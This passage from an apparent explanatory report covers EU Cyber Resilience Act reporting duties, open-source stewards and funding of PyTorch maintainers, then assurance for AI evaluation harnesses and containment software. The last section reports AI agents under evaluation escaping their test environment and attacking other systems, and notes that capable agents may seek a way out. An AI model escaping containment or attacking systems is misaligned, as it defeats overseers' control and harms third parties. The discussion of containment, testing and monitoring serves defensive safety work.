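| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The manufacturer sends each report once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes it to national response teams. The platform is live, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

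Two limits make the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) less useful for safety-critical AI. It excludes medical devices, vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules and certified aviation products, all of which have their own laws. Its reporting duty also applies only when there is reliable evidence of an attack or a severe security incident. MONAI's advisories would not have triggered this duty because they described no attack, and a wrong gradient would not trigger it either.

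Open-source projects that nobody sells are mostly exempt from the manufacturers' duties. An organisation that gives such a project sustained support may count as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties. The PyTorch Foundation is probably a steward, because it supports software that companies build into commercial products. A steward must have a documented policy for secure development and for handling vulnerabilities, according to the European Union's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024). It must also report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities can order a steward to correct its failings, according to OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist*, but the Act does not allow them to fine it.

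### Who pays the maintainers

The Act does not require anyone to fund the maintainers who will handle these reports, but it removes one reason for companies not to. Under its recitals, financial support from manufacturers does not by itself make a project a commercial activity, so a carmaker could pay for work on PyTorch without giving the project a manufacturer's duties. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must also report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written, which should help them more than a report alone.

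Most of the money for a toolkit like PyTorch comes from companies that pay their own developers to work on it, and from the foundation's members. These companies usually want new features and support for new hardware. A medical manufacturer, however, needs someone to repair a five-year-old version that few other users care about.

Manufacturers could share that cost. Suppose 20 of them use the same frozen runtime, and each assigns an engineer half-time to read reports and adapt fixes. Together they pay for the equivalent of ten full-time engineers, mostly to duplicate the same work. A shared team of four would cost each company a fifth of an engineer's salary and could keep one public list of known defects. Each company would still have to judge how a defect affects its own product. Each would also be tempted to let the others pay, so the arrangement probably needs a contract or a foundation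 that charges a fee.

### Evaluation and containment software

The standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices don't cover the software that AI developers use to test their models or keep AI agents inside a test environment. Yet a developer may release a dangerous model because an evaluation harness gave the wrong result, or lose control of an agent because its containment failed. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got out of their test environment and attacked several other systems, including Hugging Face's.

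Developers could borrow several ideas from the standards with little effort. For traceability, they could record which version of the harness produced each safety result, so that when someone finds a defect they know which release decisions to revisit. For independence, someone whose product launch doesn't depend on the result could check the scoring code. If the harness flags all 300 planted dangerous answers, the tester can use the 3/n rule to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of answers like those. That figure may not hold for real models, which may phrase dangerous answers in ways the testers did not think of.

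Containment is harder to measure because a capable agent may search for a way out. The failure rate depends on what the agent can do, so a million hours without incident with weak agents is little evidence of how the software will perform in its first hour with a stronger one. A bug bounty suits containment software better than an inference library, because outsiders who try to break out are doing roughly what the developer fears an agent will do. Developers would still need to review the design, keep the trusted part small enough to inspect, and monitor it from a separate system, as the makers of a medical device would. They would also have to repeat the attacks with each more capable model, because the danger can grow even if the software doesn't change.
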